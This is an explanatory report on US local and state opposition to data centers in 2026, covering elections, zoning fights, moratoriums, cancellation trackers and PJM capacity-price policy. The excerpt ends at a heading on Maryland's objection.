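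Researchers disagree about how much this distrust matters. According to Tom's Hardware, Andy Masley reviewed several polls and concluded that local environmental and economic harms drive the opposition. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event as Buchanan, thought that wider anxiety about AI also affects how people see data centers, though he warned against treating their other objections as irrational. Gallup's results fall somewhere between these views, since AI was a common reason for opposition but was cited much less often than resource use.

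### What the 2026 elections show

Candidates in both parties ran against data centers in 2026, and many talked about electricity prices. *Data Centers and Electricity Prices* (McDonald, 2026) noted that many midterm ads blamed data centers for higher prices, while Energy Secretary Chris Wright called data centers a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity." In Ohio, Sherrod Brown spent millions on ads calling his Republican Senate opponent "the face of data centers," according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*.

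Other candidates used different arguments. Paige Cognetti, a Democrat in a competitive Pennsylvania district, compared data center developers to earlier companies that had "left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar, 2026, *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). In Festus, Missouri, a Republican won a county primary after criticizing how officials had communicated about a $6 billion project (Washington Examiner, *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*).

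#### The primaries

The clearest results came from Michigan's August primaries, where at least 14 candidates who opposed data centers beat candidates who supported them, across both parties, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*. One of the winners, Joanna Whaley, had helped organize residents against a 26 MW project in a Detroit suburb and had promised to rein in DTE Energy, an unpopular utility. Anger about bills was part of this, but most of Michigan is outside PJM, and residents had disliked their utilities for years because of frequent outages as well as costs. The article also doesn't count opponents of data centers who lost. In Kansas, Republicans nominated Ty Masterson for governor despite attacks over tax incentives for data centers.

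#### The general election

Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Of these states, only Ohio is in PJM. Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, who had courted data centers for years but imposed new restrictions before the election, won another term. Voters also sided against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

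It is much harder to say how many votes data centers changed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites exit polls in which AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) quotes a similar result, possibly from the same poll, for "AI and data centers" as a "major or crucial factor." But when Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%.

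Both results can be right. A voter can name many major factors, but Cygnal's 1% appears to come from a question that made people choose among issues. Someone furious about an electric bill would probably have chosen the cost of living, so the 1% doesn't measure how much bills mattered. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a pre-election AP-NORC survey also found living costs well ahead of AI among voters' concerns.

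The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that the backlash helped Democrats win Congress. They point out that 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans oppose local data centers, and that voters associate Republicans with the AI industry. Their argument is plausible, but CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a local data center and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. The issue can decide a race only if people switch sides or turn out because of it, which most likely happened in local contests.

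### A comparison that would settle it

To find out whether PJM's prices increased opposition, a pollster would need to ask the same question inside and outside PJM, before and after June 2025. If bills mattered, opposition should have risen more in PJM counties than in similar counties elsewhere. The counties would need about the same number of proposed data centers, since a new proposal nearby can raise opposition on its own.

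Comparing opposition on either side of PJM's boundary in Illinois would be a poor test of whether rising bills cause it. Ameren's customers are outside PJM but also had a steep rise in capacity costs, so a similar increase in opposition on both sides could mean either that bills had no effect or that they had the same effect on everyone. A better test would compare customers by their utility's actual bill increase, from New Jersey households, whose bills rose by 17% to 20% in a single month, to customers whose bills hardly changed.

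A pollster who surveyed new people each time would need roughly 12,500 respondents, with about 3,100 in each of the two groups before the increase and another 3,100 in each after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups in how much opposition changed. Interviewing the same people twice, as Annenberg did, would require fewer. The "before" answers, from early 2025, would have to come from existing polls, and most of those were too small.

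No one appears to have published such a comparison at the level of counties or utilities. Pew could do part of it now with its summer 2026 survey of 10,548 adults. The survey probably included about 2,100 people in PJM's territory, enough to detect a gap of around 4 percentage points between them and everyone else. That would show whether people in PJM are more uncomfortable with a local data center today, but not whether their bills are the reason.

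## How do residents and states stop data centers, and how often do they succeed?

Residents most often stop a data center by persuading a county board or city council not to rezone land for it. They also use lawsuits, ballot measures and elections. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Opposition probably stopped fewer than that, because some of those projects would have failed anyway and others may come back at a different site.

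### From land purchase to construction

A developer often starts by buying an option on land, a contract that lets it purchase the land later at an agreed price. If the county refuses permission to build, the developer can let the option lapse and lose only what it spent on the option and the planning work. The developer also asks the local utility whether and when it could supply power. Both steps usually happen in private.

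The public part begins when the developer applies to the local government. The details vary by state, but a large project on farmland typically goes through steps like these, some at the same time.

| Step | Who decides | What opponents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer secures land and asks for power | Landowners and the utility | Ask officials for a moratorium |
| Change to the county's long-range land-use plan | Elected board | Speak at hearings, campaign in elections |
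| Rezoning of the site | Elected board, on a planning commission's advice | Speak at hearings, force a referendum, sue |
| State environmental permits | State agency | Submit comments, appeal |
| Site plan and building permits | Mostly local staff | Little, unless the law requires a hearing |
| New substations and power lines | State and local authorities | Contest the need or the route |

Some projects don't need a rezoning vote. Where the zoning already allows data centers, a developer can build "by right," meaning that county staff must approve any plan that follows the rules. Opponents therefore have to get the zoning changed before the developer applies. In September 2026, the board of Prince William County, Virginia, voted unanimously to end these automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

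#### Moratoriums

A local moratorium stops officials from approving data centers for a set time, usually so that they can write rules on matters such as noise, water and distance from homes. Some places now adopt one before any developer has applied. Data Center Watch (2026), which tracks local opposition for the AI research company 10a Labs, gives several examples in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, which also had no proposal, stopped approvals through 2031 because its water supply is limited.

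Opponents have a legal advantage if they act early. In most states, a developer that already has its permits and has started work can finish under the old rules, so a late moratorium may stop only later projects. Moratoriums also expire, and unless officials have written stricter rules by then, the developer can apply again.

#### Rezoning hearings

An appointed planning or zoning commission usually holds the first hearing and makes a recommendation, which the elected board or council can ignore. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million data center campus in July 2024, and the city council approved it two months later, according to Data Center Watch's 2025 report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. In Peculiar, Missouri, opponents of a $1.5 billion project got the city to remove data centers from its zoning code, which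 went further than denying a single project.

Opponents can sometimes stop a data center without winning a vote. Delay costs developers money, and some withdraw before officials decide. Natelli Investments dropped a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, in early 2026 after protests and petitions. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company instead blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction.

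#### Removing officials

Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled the project a month later. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed all the town council members who had supported an Amazon data center.

Newly elected officials can't always undo what their predecessors approved. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project in December 2023. Within months, a newly elected board voted to renegotiate the deal. It also considered turning more than 500 acres of Amazon's land back into farmland. A year later, the board and Amazon were still in dispute.

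#### Lawsuits

Courts generally give local governments wide discretion over land use, so opponents' lawsuits tend to challenge how officials made a decision. Courts can void an approval because of a missed deadline or a faulty public notice.

Developers have also begun suing to overturn local refusals and have already won some cases, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported.

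#### Substations and power lines

Opponents who lose the zoning fight sometimes try to block the project's power supply. In 2022, Fairfax County, Virginia, indefinitely deferred a $165 million data center after neighbors organized against it. The company reapplied in 2024 and won initial approval, and the neighbors then fought the substation and transmission lines that the data center would need.

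### The Digital Gateway in Prince William County

The Digital Gateway would have put as many as 37 buildings, some of them 100 feet tall, on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park in Northern Virginia. Supporters called it the largest data center development in the world. Opponents took more than five years to defeat it. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) gives the history, based on reporting by Northern Virginia Magazine.

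The idea came from landowners along a rural road called Pageland Lane, who told county board members in late 2020 that they wanted to sell to data center developers. The site was outside the district that the county had set aside for data centers, so the project needed both a change to the county's long-range plan and rezonings. The board changed the plan in November 2022 and approved the rezonings for the developers, QTS and Compass Datacenters, in December 2023 after a 27-hour meeting.

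The board's main reason was money. Ann Wheeler, then its chair, said the county depended heavily on property taxes from homes and wanted more from businesses. It expected the project to bring $5 billion to $20 billion in investment. Opponents objected to construction on or near the battlefield, and to the 14 substations and several 500-kilovolt lines in the plans.

Residents and activist groups filed at least three lawsuits. A county judge dismissed one in October 2024, but the Virginia Court of Appeals later voided the rezonings. The court ruled on whether the county had given the public proper notice, so the case did not settle whether data centers belonged beside a battlefield. The court left the change to the long-range plan in place.

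The dispute then went to the Virginia Supreme Court as *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association*. In June 2026, another judge paused a related lawsuit against QTS to wait for the outcome (Potomac Local News, *Pageland Lane Suit Against QTS Developer Paused*, 2026). The Supreme Court never decided the case because QTS dropped its appeal at the start of July (Soisson, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*, 2026). *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (Potomac Local News, 2026) described this as the final appeal, which leaves the rezonings void.

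#### What defeated the project

The lawsuit succeeded partly because of an election. A county can normally fix a faulty notice by advertising the hearing again and holding a new vote. But by the time the court ruled, voters had removed the board members who supported the project. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, said the new board would not have approved it again, and that public opposition was "ultimately what killed the project." King George County's long dispute with Amazon suggests that an election alone might not have been enough either.

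The new board has kept refusing large projects. Days after QTS gave up, the board unanimously rejected a plan change for another campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). The county may find it easier to refuse because it already hosts many data centers. Wheeler said the county's budget projected about $65 million in data center revenue for fiscal 2020 and about $550 million for fiscal 2027.

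The Digital Gateway was also far larger than most projects. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that opposed it, estimated that it would have needed 3 to 6 gigawatts. Even if PJM's 2028/2029 forecast had included all 6 gigawatts, removing them would have left the region about 1.2 gigawatts short and the capacity price at its cap.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

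Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Two other organizations publish counts of cancellations. All figures in this table are for the whole United States.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
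| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Canceled | not reported | $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Canceled | not reported | $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 canceled data center projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). Local governments stopped 11 of them, seven by denying the projects and four by banning data centers in their zoning, and developers withdrew the other five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Data Center Watch's figures for 2025 come from Fortune, and those for the second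 quarter of 2026 come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

#### "Blocked" and "delayed"

Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when local authorities deny it permits or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. A delayed project has fallen behind its original schedule, but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed. A similar proposal at a nearby site counts as a new project, so the old one stays blocked.

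For early 2026, Data Center Watch has published only a combined total of $130 billion in blocked and delayed projects, and it sells the detailed report. Its 2025 report listed $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, about $37 billion of the total would be blocked.

Heatmap's figures suggest that a much larger share was blocked. They imply about $130 billion in cancellations for the first half of 2026, when Data Center Watch counted $198 billion in blocked and delayed projects combined. About two-thirds of that total would have been blocked if the two lists covered the same projects, but they probably don't.

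A delay can also be minor. The 2025 report's list of delayed projects includes a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that officials had already approved 3 to 2. It was listed partly because it still needed a substation and power lines.

#### What the dollar figures mean

The dollar figures are planned investment, mostly as developers announced it, not actual losses. A developer may plan to spend the money over many years, or may never have raised it. Data Center Watch valued the Digital Gateway at $24.7 billion, more than half the delayed investment in its 2025 report, while the county's projection started at $5 billion.

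The totals also leave things out. Heatmap found that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so it considers its own figure an undercount. Heatmap's total for the third quarter is still twice Relae's, although both count only cancellations. A reader should treat any of these totals as a rough indication of scale. (Relae's $64 billion also happens to match the total in Data Center Watch's 2025 report, which covers a different period.)

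#### Did opposition cause the cancellations?

The trackers look for projects with both local opposition and a setback, but the opposition doesn't always cause the setback. Data Center Watch acknowledges in its 2025 report that power supply, regulation, incentives and market conditions also hold projects up. The cause is hard to determine in cases like the Wake County project, where officials may have changed the zoning partly in response to the protests.

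Heatmap and Data Center Watch both sell information about local opposition, so they benefit if developers see it as a serious risk. Their totals are worth checking for that reason, but this incentive doesn't justify dismissing them. The 2025 report lists the place, developer and decision for each case, which makes the cases easy to verify.

#### Opposition groups

Data Center Watch counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 at the end of March 2026. Maryland, Ohio and Texas had the most, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. By the end of June the count had risen only to 843. Opposition certainly spread over the winter, but the sudden jump followed by almost no growth may also reflect a change in how thoroughly Data Center Watch searched. Its first report covered only 28 states.

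The number of groups is also a poor measure of how many people belong to them. Data Center Watch counts both informal groups that organize on social media around a single project and chapters of national organizations with paid staff.

### How often do opponents win?

Data center cancellations after local opposition rose from two in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Heatmap data reported in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reported that nearly 100 projects faced some opposition in 2025, so about a quarter of contested projects were canceled that year. The share was about half in 2026.

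Opponents have a lower success rate when projects are measured by value. Heatmap estimates canceled investment in 2026 at $260 billion and investment now facing sustained opposition at roughly $1 trillion. If the $1 trillion excludes canceled projects, about a fifth of the contested investment has been canceled. Many of the largest disputes may still be unresolved, since the one over the Digital Gateway took more than five years.

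The success rate is higher if delays count as victories. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* found that 66% of the protested projects it tracked that quarter were blocked or delayed. These rates don't apply to data centers in general, because they leave out projects that nobody fought. Opponents may also put more effort into projects that already look weak.

#### Projects that were speculative or came back

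No tracker has published the share of stopped projects that were speculative, meaning the developer had no customer, financing or firm power supply. The share could be large, because options to buy farmland are cheap and developers sometimes pursue several sites for one project. Some of the stopped projects may therefore be duplicates of data centers that developers will build elsewhere.

The evidence on whether blocked projects come back is better, but it covers only a handful of cases. Data Center Watch's 2025 report lists six blocked projects worth about $17.8 billion. The largest was a $14 billion project in Arizona. A company called Tract withdrew it in May 2024 after residents objected, then announced a similar project nearby three months later, this time with the local mayor's support.

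Another developer, DC Blox, withdrew a $500 million project near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024. It returned in February 2025 with a building a third of the size on the same site, farther from homes and on land that needed no rezoning. Together, the two projects made up 81% of the blocked investment. One very large project accounts for most of that share, so the percentage can't be applied to 2026, but it shows that a "blocked" total may be a poor guide to what developers eventually build.

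The error can also go the other way, as with the Digital Gateway, which was on the delayed list in 2025 and is now dead. To measure what opponents prevent, a researcher would have to follow every stopped project for several years and record whether it had a customer and a power supply when it stopped. The DC Blox case suggests recording design changes too, because residents who fail to stop a project may still get a smaller or quieter one.

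### Ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio, which is in PJM. Bonatesta (2026) lists them all in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections.

| Type of measure | Total | In Ohio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | 3 | All passed |
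| Partial ban, such as on large data centers only | 12 | 8 | All passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | 0 | All passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | 2 | Both passed |
| Public vote required for certain projects | 2 | 1 | Both passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | 0 | Both passed |
| Non-binding statement for data centers | 7 | 1 | All failed |
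| Rezoning or new permitted use | 5 | 4 | All failed |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | 1 | Failed |
| Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | 0 | Failed |

Voters rejected only one limit on data centers, the review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, including all seven in Illinois and the only one in New Jersey. Voters decided against data centers on 31 of the 32 binding measures.

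Binding measures vary in how strictly they limit data centers. A full ban keeps data centers out until someone repeals it or a court strikes it down. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day, so a developer can still build there if voters approve. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected a set of terms for the village's negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX, not the data center itself.

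Four of the Ohio measures were rezonings in the city of Wilmington, the seat of Clinton County, where residents had earlier fought over solar farms and a possible Amazon site.

The record is 40 to 1 partly because these votes take place where people are already fighting about data centers. A town with no proposal, or with a popular one, has little reason to hold a vote. The record shows that opponents can win almost any local vote they get onto the ballot, but it isn't an estimate of national opinion.

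Six earlier votes in 2026 also went against data centers. Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Monterey Park, California, were among the places that voted before November. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on two more measures in December, and Mandan, North Dakota, on one.

### Statewide pauses

Data Center Watch counted more than 300 data center bills filed in state legislatures in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April on data centers drawing 20 MW or more. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it but said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay that had strong local support.

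#### New York

New York, which is outside PJM, became the first state with a statewide data center pause on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order covers data centers able to use 50 MW or more, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. It applies only to discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, meaning permits that require the agency's judgment.

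Developers can still build some data centers under the order. It doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead. It exempts applications that the department had declared complete before July 14, and data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. A developer could also avoid the order by designing a project to use slightly less than 50 MW.

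The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has said the study will take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

The legislature had passed a broader bill on June 4, but Hochul had not signed it when she issued the order. The bill would classify a data center as large at 20 MW and apply some requirements to smaller ones, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Developers who plan around the 50 MW limit could therefore face a lower one later. Unlike the order, the bill would also exempt projects already under construction.

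#### Texas

Data Center Watch describes Governor Greg Abbott's August 2026 order in Texas as a statewide pause on grid connections combined with an audit of projects, while Heatmap calls it a moratorium on data centers. The first description is more specific. A pause on grid connections would not by itself forbid construction, and a data center with its own power plant might still be able to open.

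The order may also explain why *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt* (Perrotta, August 2026) reports far more halted projects than any tracker. A figure in the thousands is plausible only if it includes every request held up by a statewide pause, and many of those requests would never have become data centers. Heatmap's $260 billion total excludes some projects stalled by state moratoriums.

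### Tax incentives and PJM states

States can also withdraw tax breaks, which discourages data centers without banning them. Illinois has halted new tax incentives for data centers, and Maine's governor signed a law excluding them from state incentives when she vetoed the moratorium. The effect depends on whether neighboring states keep their incentives, since a developer that wants PJM power can choose among 13 states.

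Within PJM, most of the pauses and bans have come from cities and counties.

- In Ohio, Cleveland's city council approved a temporary pause on new standalone data centers. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) included Ohio among the states that could act next.
- In Maryland, Prince George's County has paused data center development, according to Fortune.
- In Virginia, county boards have made the most important decisions, as in Prince William.
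- In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro imposed new restrictions before the November election. Towns there have less freedom to ban data centers, because state law generally requires each municipality to allow every lawful use of land somewhere within its borders. A town with an outright ban could lose in court, so it may do better to choose where data centers can go and set strict conditions.
- In New Jersey, the one local measure on the November ballot asked voters to express support for data centers, and they declined.

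When one county bans data centers, developers can try the next. A statewide pause would prevent this, but it would also stop projects that local people want, which is why Maine's governor vetoed a proposed pause in her state.

### The federal government

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes safeguards. After the November election, some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium, the Alabama Reflector reported. One was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls what bills reach the House floor. A moratorium would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

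President Trump is unlikely to sign one. He has said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). He has also called the opposition a "China PR thing," which experts told PolitiFact was exaggerated. Rogelberg also found little evidence of Chinese interference. The administration's support helps developers only a little against local opponents, because local authorities make most permitting decisions.

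## Which plans would make data centers pay their own power costs?

No rule in force in early December 2026 makes data centers in PJM cover everything they add to other people's power costs. The price cap saves customers a lot of money, but data centers pay the lower price too. FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut power first to new data centers that don't bring their own capacity, and PJM has postponed its plan to buy extra power plants. Ohio makes data centers pay for the power lines they ask for even if they don't use them, but that doesn't directly affect the capacity price.

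| Plan | Who pays | If the data center never arrives | In a shortage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap | All customers, at a lower price | All customers still pay for the forecast | Everyone shares the risk | In force until May 2030 |
| Interim service | Data centers that bring capacity | PJM has bought nothing for it | New data centers without capacity lose power first | Rejected, except the registry |
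| Backstop procurement | New data centers, if states and utilities arrange it | Local customers may pay for up to 15 years | More plants make a shortage less likely | Postponed |
| Separate auction | Data centers | The data center, if it had to commit money | Depends on the rules | Proposal |
| AEP Ohio's special rate | Data centers, for power lines | The data center, up to a limit | No change | In force |
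| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Companies that signed | The same companies, if they keep their word | Companies offer their backup generators | Voluntary |

### The price cap

The cap began with a lawsuit that Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro filed against PJM in December 2024. The settlement lowered the maximum capacity price from about $500 per megawatt-day to about $325 and set a floor of about $175, which protects plant owners if prices collapse. FERC extended both limits in April 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

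The Pennsylvania Governor's Office says the cap saved customers across PJM $8.3 billion in the July 2025 auction and $9.9 billion in the December 2025 auction. The Maryland Energy Administration's *Governor Moore Announces PJM Price Cap Saved Customers $13.3 Billion* gives the savings for the July 2026 auction, bringing the total to $31.5 billion. Customers owe $48.9 billion for the three auctions, so the cap reduced the cost by about 39%.

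Shapiro's office expects the latest auction to save the average Pennsylvania household about $207 in the 2028/2029 delivery year. That estimate is reasonable, since the cap lowered the capacity price by $230 per megawatt-day, or about $84 per kilowatt each year. A home that needs 2.5 kilowatts of capacity would therefore save about $210.

The savings depend on what the price would have been without the temporary cap. PJM's ordinary demand curve already set a higher limit of $555 for 2028/2029, almost exactly the price in PJM's simulation.

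The cap doesn't move costs from households to data centers. Data centers make up about 13% of the peak demand that PJM forecast for 2028/2029. If they all open and pay for capacity in proportion, they will get about $1.7 billion of the $13.3 billion in savings.

#### Does the cap keep developers from building?

Power plant owners argue that a low cap hides the shortage from investors. LS Power (2026), which owns and develops plants, told PJM that $325 is only 1.1 times what a new plant needs from the capacity market after its earnings from selling energy. A plant runs for decades and will see years of low prices, so investors need some years of very high prices to make up for them, and the cap rules those out. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy goes further, saying that new plants need "significantly more" than $325 to be viable, Utility Dive reported.

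The July 2026 auction drew only about 525 MW of new capacity, including 208 MW from upgrades to existing plants. Even without the price cap, it could hardly have brought in a new gas turbine by June 2028, because PJM held the auction only 23 months ahead and LS Power estimates that a new turbine takes at least 44 months to develop.

For the same reason, supporters of the cap say that higher prices would mostly enrich the owners of existing plants. Three of them, Constellation, Vistra and Talen, together already expect about $4.7 billion from the latest auction. LS Power responds that developers have to see a high price before they start, even if the plant opens years later. It points out that FERC accepted this reasoning in January 2026, though FERC still extended the cap three months later.

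Both arguments are right about different periods. The cap deters little new supply in auctions held this late, but it could discourage more plants the longer it lasts. One FERC commissioner who voted for the extension warned in *Docket No. ER26-1556-000* that extending the cap without other reforms "will only make the situation in PJM more challenging."

Removing the cap might not be enough either. PJM's auctions guarantee a price for one year, and PJM's board (2026) has acknowledged that this may not give investors what they now require. PJM calls the problem a "credibility trap" in a white paper, according to Perkins Coie's *PJM Proposes Reliability Reset While FERC Questions Its Governance*. High prices show that the region needs power plants, but lenders may not trust those prices to last.

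The Buckeye Institute (2026), an Ohio think tank, and its allies objected that a uniform cap spreads capacity costs across states, at the expense of customers in states with plenty of power plants, such as Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia.

### PJM's interim service for new data centers

In August 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It would have required new customers of 50 MW or more, including data centers, either to contract for their own capacity or, from June 2027, to cut their use of grid power during heat waves, cold snaps and other times of strain. Chilsen (2026), who writes for the Citizens Utility Board, notes that these cuts would have come before PJM's other pre-emergency measures.

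PJM would also have left these customers out of the demand that sets the capacity price. Its board had first wanted to include them, which would have made everyone else pay for capacity to serve customers whose power PJM planned to cut. Chilsen called the reversal a big win for consumers.

The invented region from earlier shows why. It had 950 MW of existing capacity and needed 900 MW before a 100 MW data center arrived. Under the interim service, the region would keep buying 900 MW at $100, so its original customers would pay $90,000 a day. They would pay $225,000 in the ordinary auction, or $171,000 with the $200 cap. The data center would pay nothing for capacity, but it would have to give up at least half of its power on the hottest day of the year.

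If the data center never opened, nobody would have bought capacity for it. This is the plan's biggest advantage over the current system, in which a forecast alone can raise the price.

The savings in PJM would have started slowly, because the auction price would likely have stayed at the cap until about 7,300 MW of data centers left the forecast. The first data centers to choose curtailment would have lowered other customers' risk of outages but not their bills. The plan also covered only new customers, so existing data centers would have stayed in the auction.

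#### Objections from data centers and others

PJM had tried something similar in 2025, when it proposed to make certain large customers subject to curtailment without buying capacity for them. According to the trade group Advanced Energy United, PJM received nearly 200 pages of comments, many strongly opposed, and withdrew the idea within weeks. Data center companies were among the opponents. A company that has promised its customers uninterrupted computing can't easily accept uncertain power, and it can fairly ask why a new 49 MW factory should get better service than a 50 MW data center.

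Staff of the region's state utility commissions were more open to curtailable service. In a position paper, their organization, OPSI (2025), treated it as a temporary measure until supply caught up with demand. The Illinois and New Jersey commissions abstained.

Consumer advocates worried instead that households could end up paying a data center to give up capacity it had never bought. The 2026 plan allowed data centers to be paid for cutting their power use and let states decide which customers would fund the payments. PJM noted that data centers could waive the payment.

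#### What FERC decided

FERC rejected the interim service on October 9, 2026. It found that curtailing large customers who don't bring matching new generation intrudes on states' authority and may be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The ruling leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

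States may be able to do what PJM can't, since they regulate the utilities that deliver the power. But many states would have to act. If Ohio made new data centers accept curtailment and Indiana didn't, a developer could build in Indiana, and Ohio households would still pay a capacity price that reflected the new data center's demand.

FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its registry of such customers. The registry identifies the customers causing new demand, which states and utilities need in order to bill them, but it doesn't impose any charges itself.

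A registry could also help with projects that never open. In a rare filing at FERC, the US Department of Energy argued that PJM should be able to track continuously whether a project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled," so that costs go to the customers responsible (quoted in Howland (2026), *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). PJM's customers are already paying for data centers that exist only in forecasts, so this tracking may be the more useful half of the plan.

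PJM has since proposed to study new large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). This would make it easier to see whether a data center and the plant meant to serve it will be ready at the same time, but it wouldn't require the data center to supply a plant.

### The backstop procurement

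PJM also wants to buy new capacity outside its regular auction, in a one-time purchase it calls a backstop. PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the original terms. PJM aimed to buy the 6,831 MW by which the July auction fell short, minus any new supply that utilities or data centers had arranged themselves. Only new resources could take part, and they had to be running by June 2032.

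The main attraction for developers is a price that lasts up to 15 years, through May 2043. Each developer names a price, and PJM takes the projects that can start earliest, then the cheapest among those. The average price can't exceed $555 per megawatt-day.

The plant must also offer its capacity in PJM's regular auctions at $0, which guarantees that it gets picked. If the auction price is below its contract price, it receives a top-up. For example, a 500 MW plant with a contract price of $500 per megawatt per day would get $325 from an auction at the current cap and a top-up of $175, or about $32 million a year. Under such contracts, the plant normally pays money back when the auction price is higher than the contract price.

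The top-ups would cost about $573 million a year at the full target and the highest average price, if the auction price stayed at $325. If every customer who buys through the auction shared that cost evenly, a home that takes 2.5 kilowatts to serve would pay about $10 a year.

The top-ups would grow if the auction price fell, nearly doubling to about $1.1 billion a year at a price of $100. The price could fall that far if developers canceled many data centers and left the region with spare capacity. Customers would save far more on the rest of their capacity than they lost on the top-ups, but they would be paying extra for plants the region no longer needed.

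#### Who would pay?

PJM planned to divide the cost among utility areas according to how much it expected each area's demand to grow between the summers of 2026 and 2028. An area with many planned data centers would pay the most. Each area's share would stay fixed for the whole term, even if its data centers never opened.

Within each area, the utility was supposed to assign the cost to customers. If it didn't, PJM would charge everyone there, including households. PJM can't regulate retail rates, so it could do little more than ask states to protect their residents. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM said the plan's success depended on states doing so.

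According to PJM, its members strongly preferred direct contracts between buyers and sellers. PJM set up a parallel program to match data centers with developers of new plants. Participation is voluntary, and every megawatt the two sides agree on reduces the amount PJM has to buy.

Developers would carry some of the risk of delay. If a plant was late, its owner would owe 20% of the contract price until it opened, and after three years PJM would cancel the contract. The owner of the 500 MW plant in the example would owe about $18 million a year. Owners would be excused if the only cause of the delay was unfinished work on the grid.

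#### Maryland's objection

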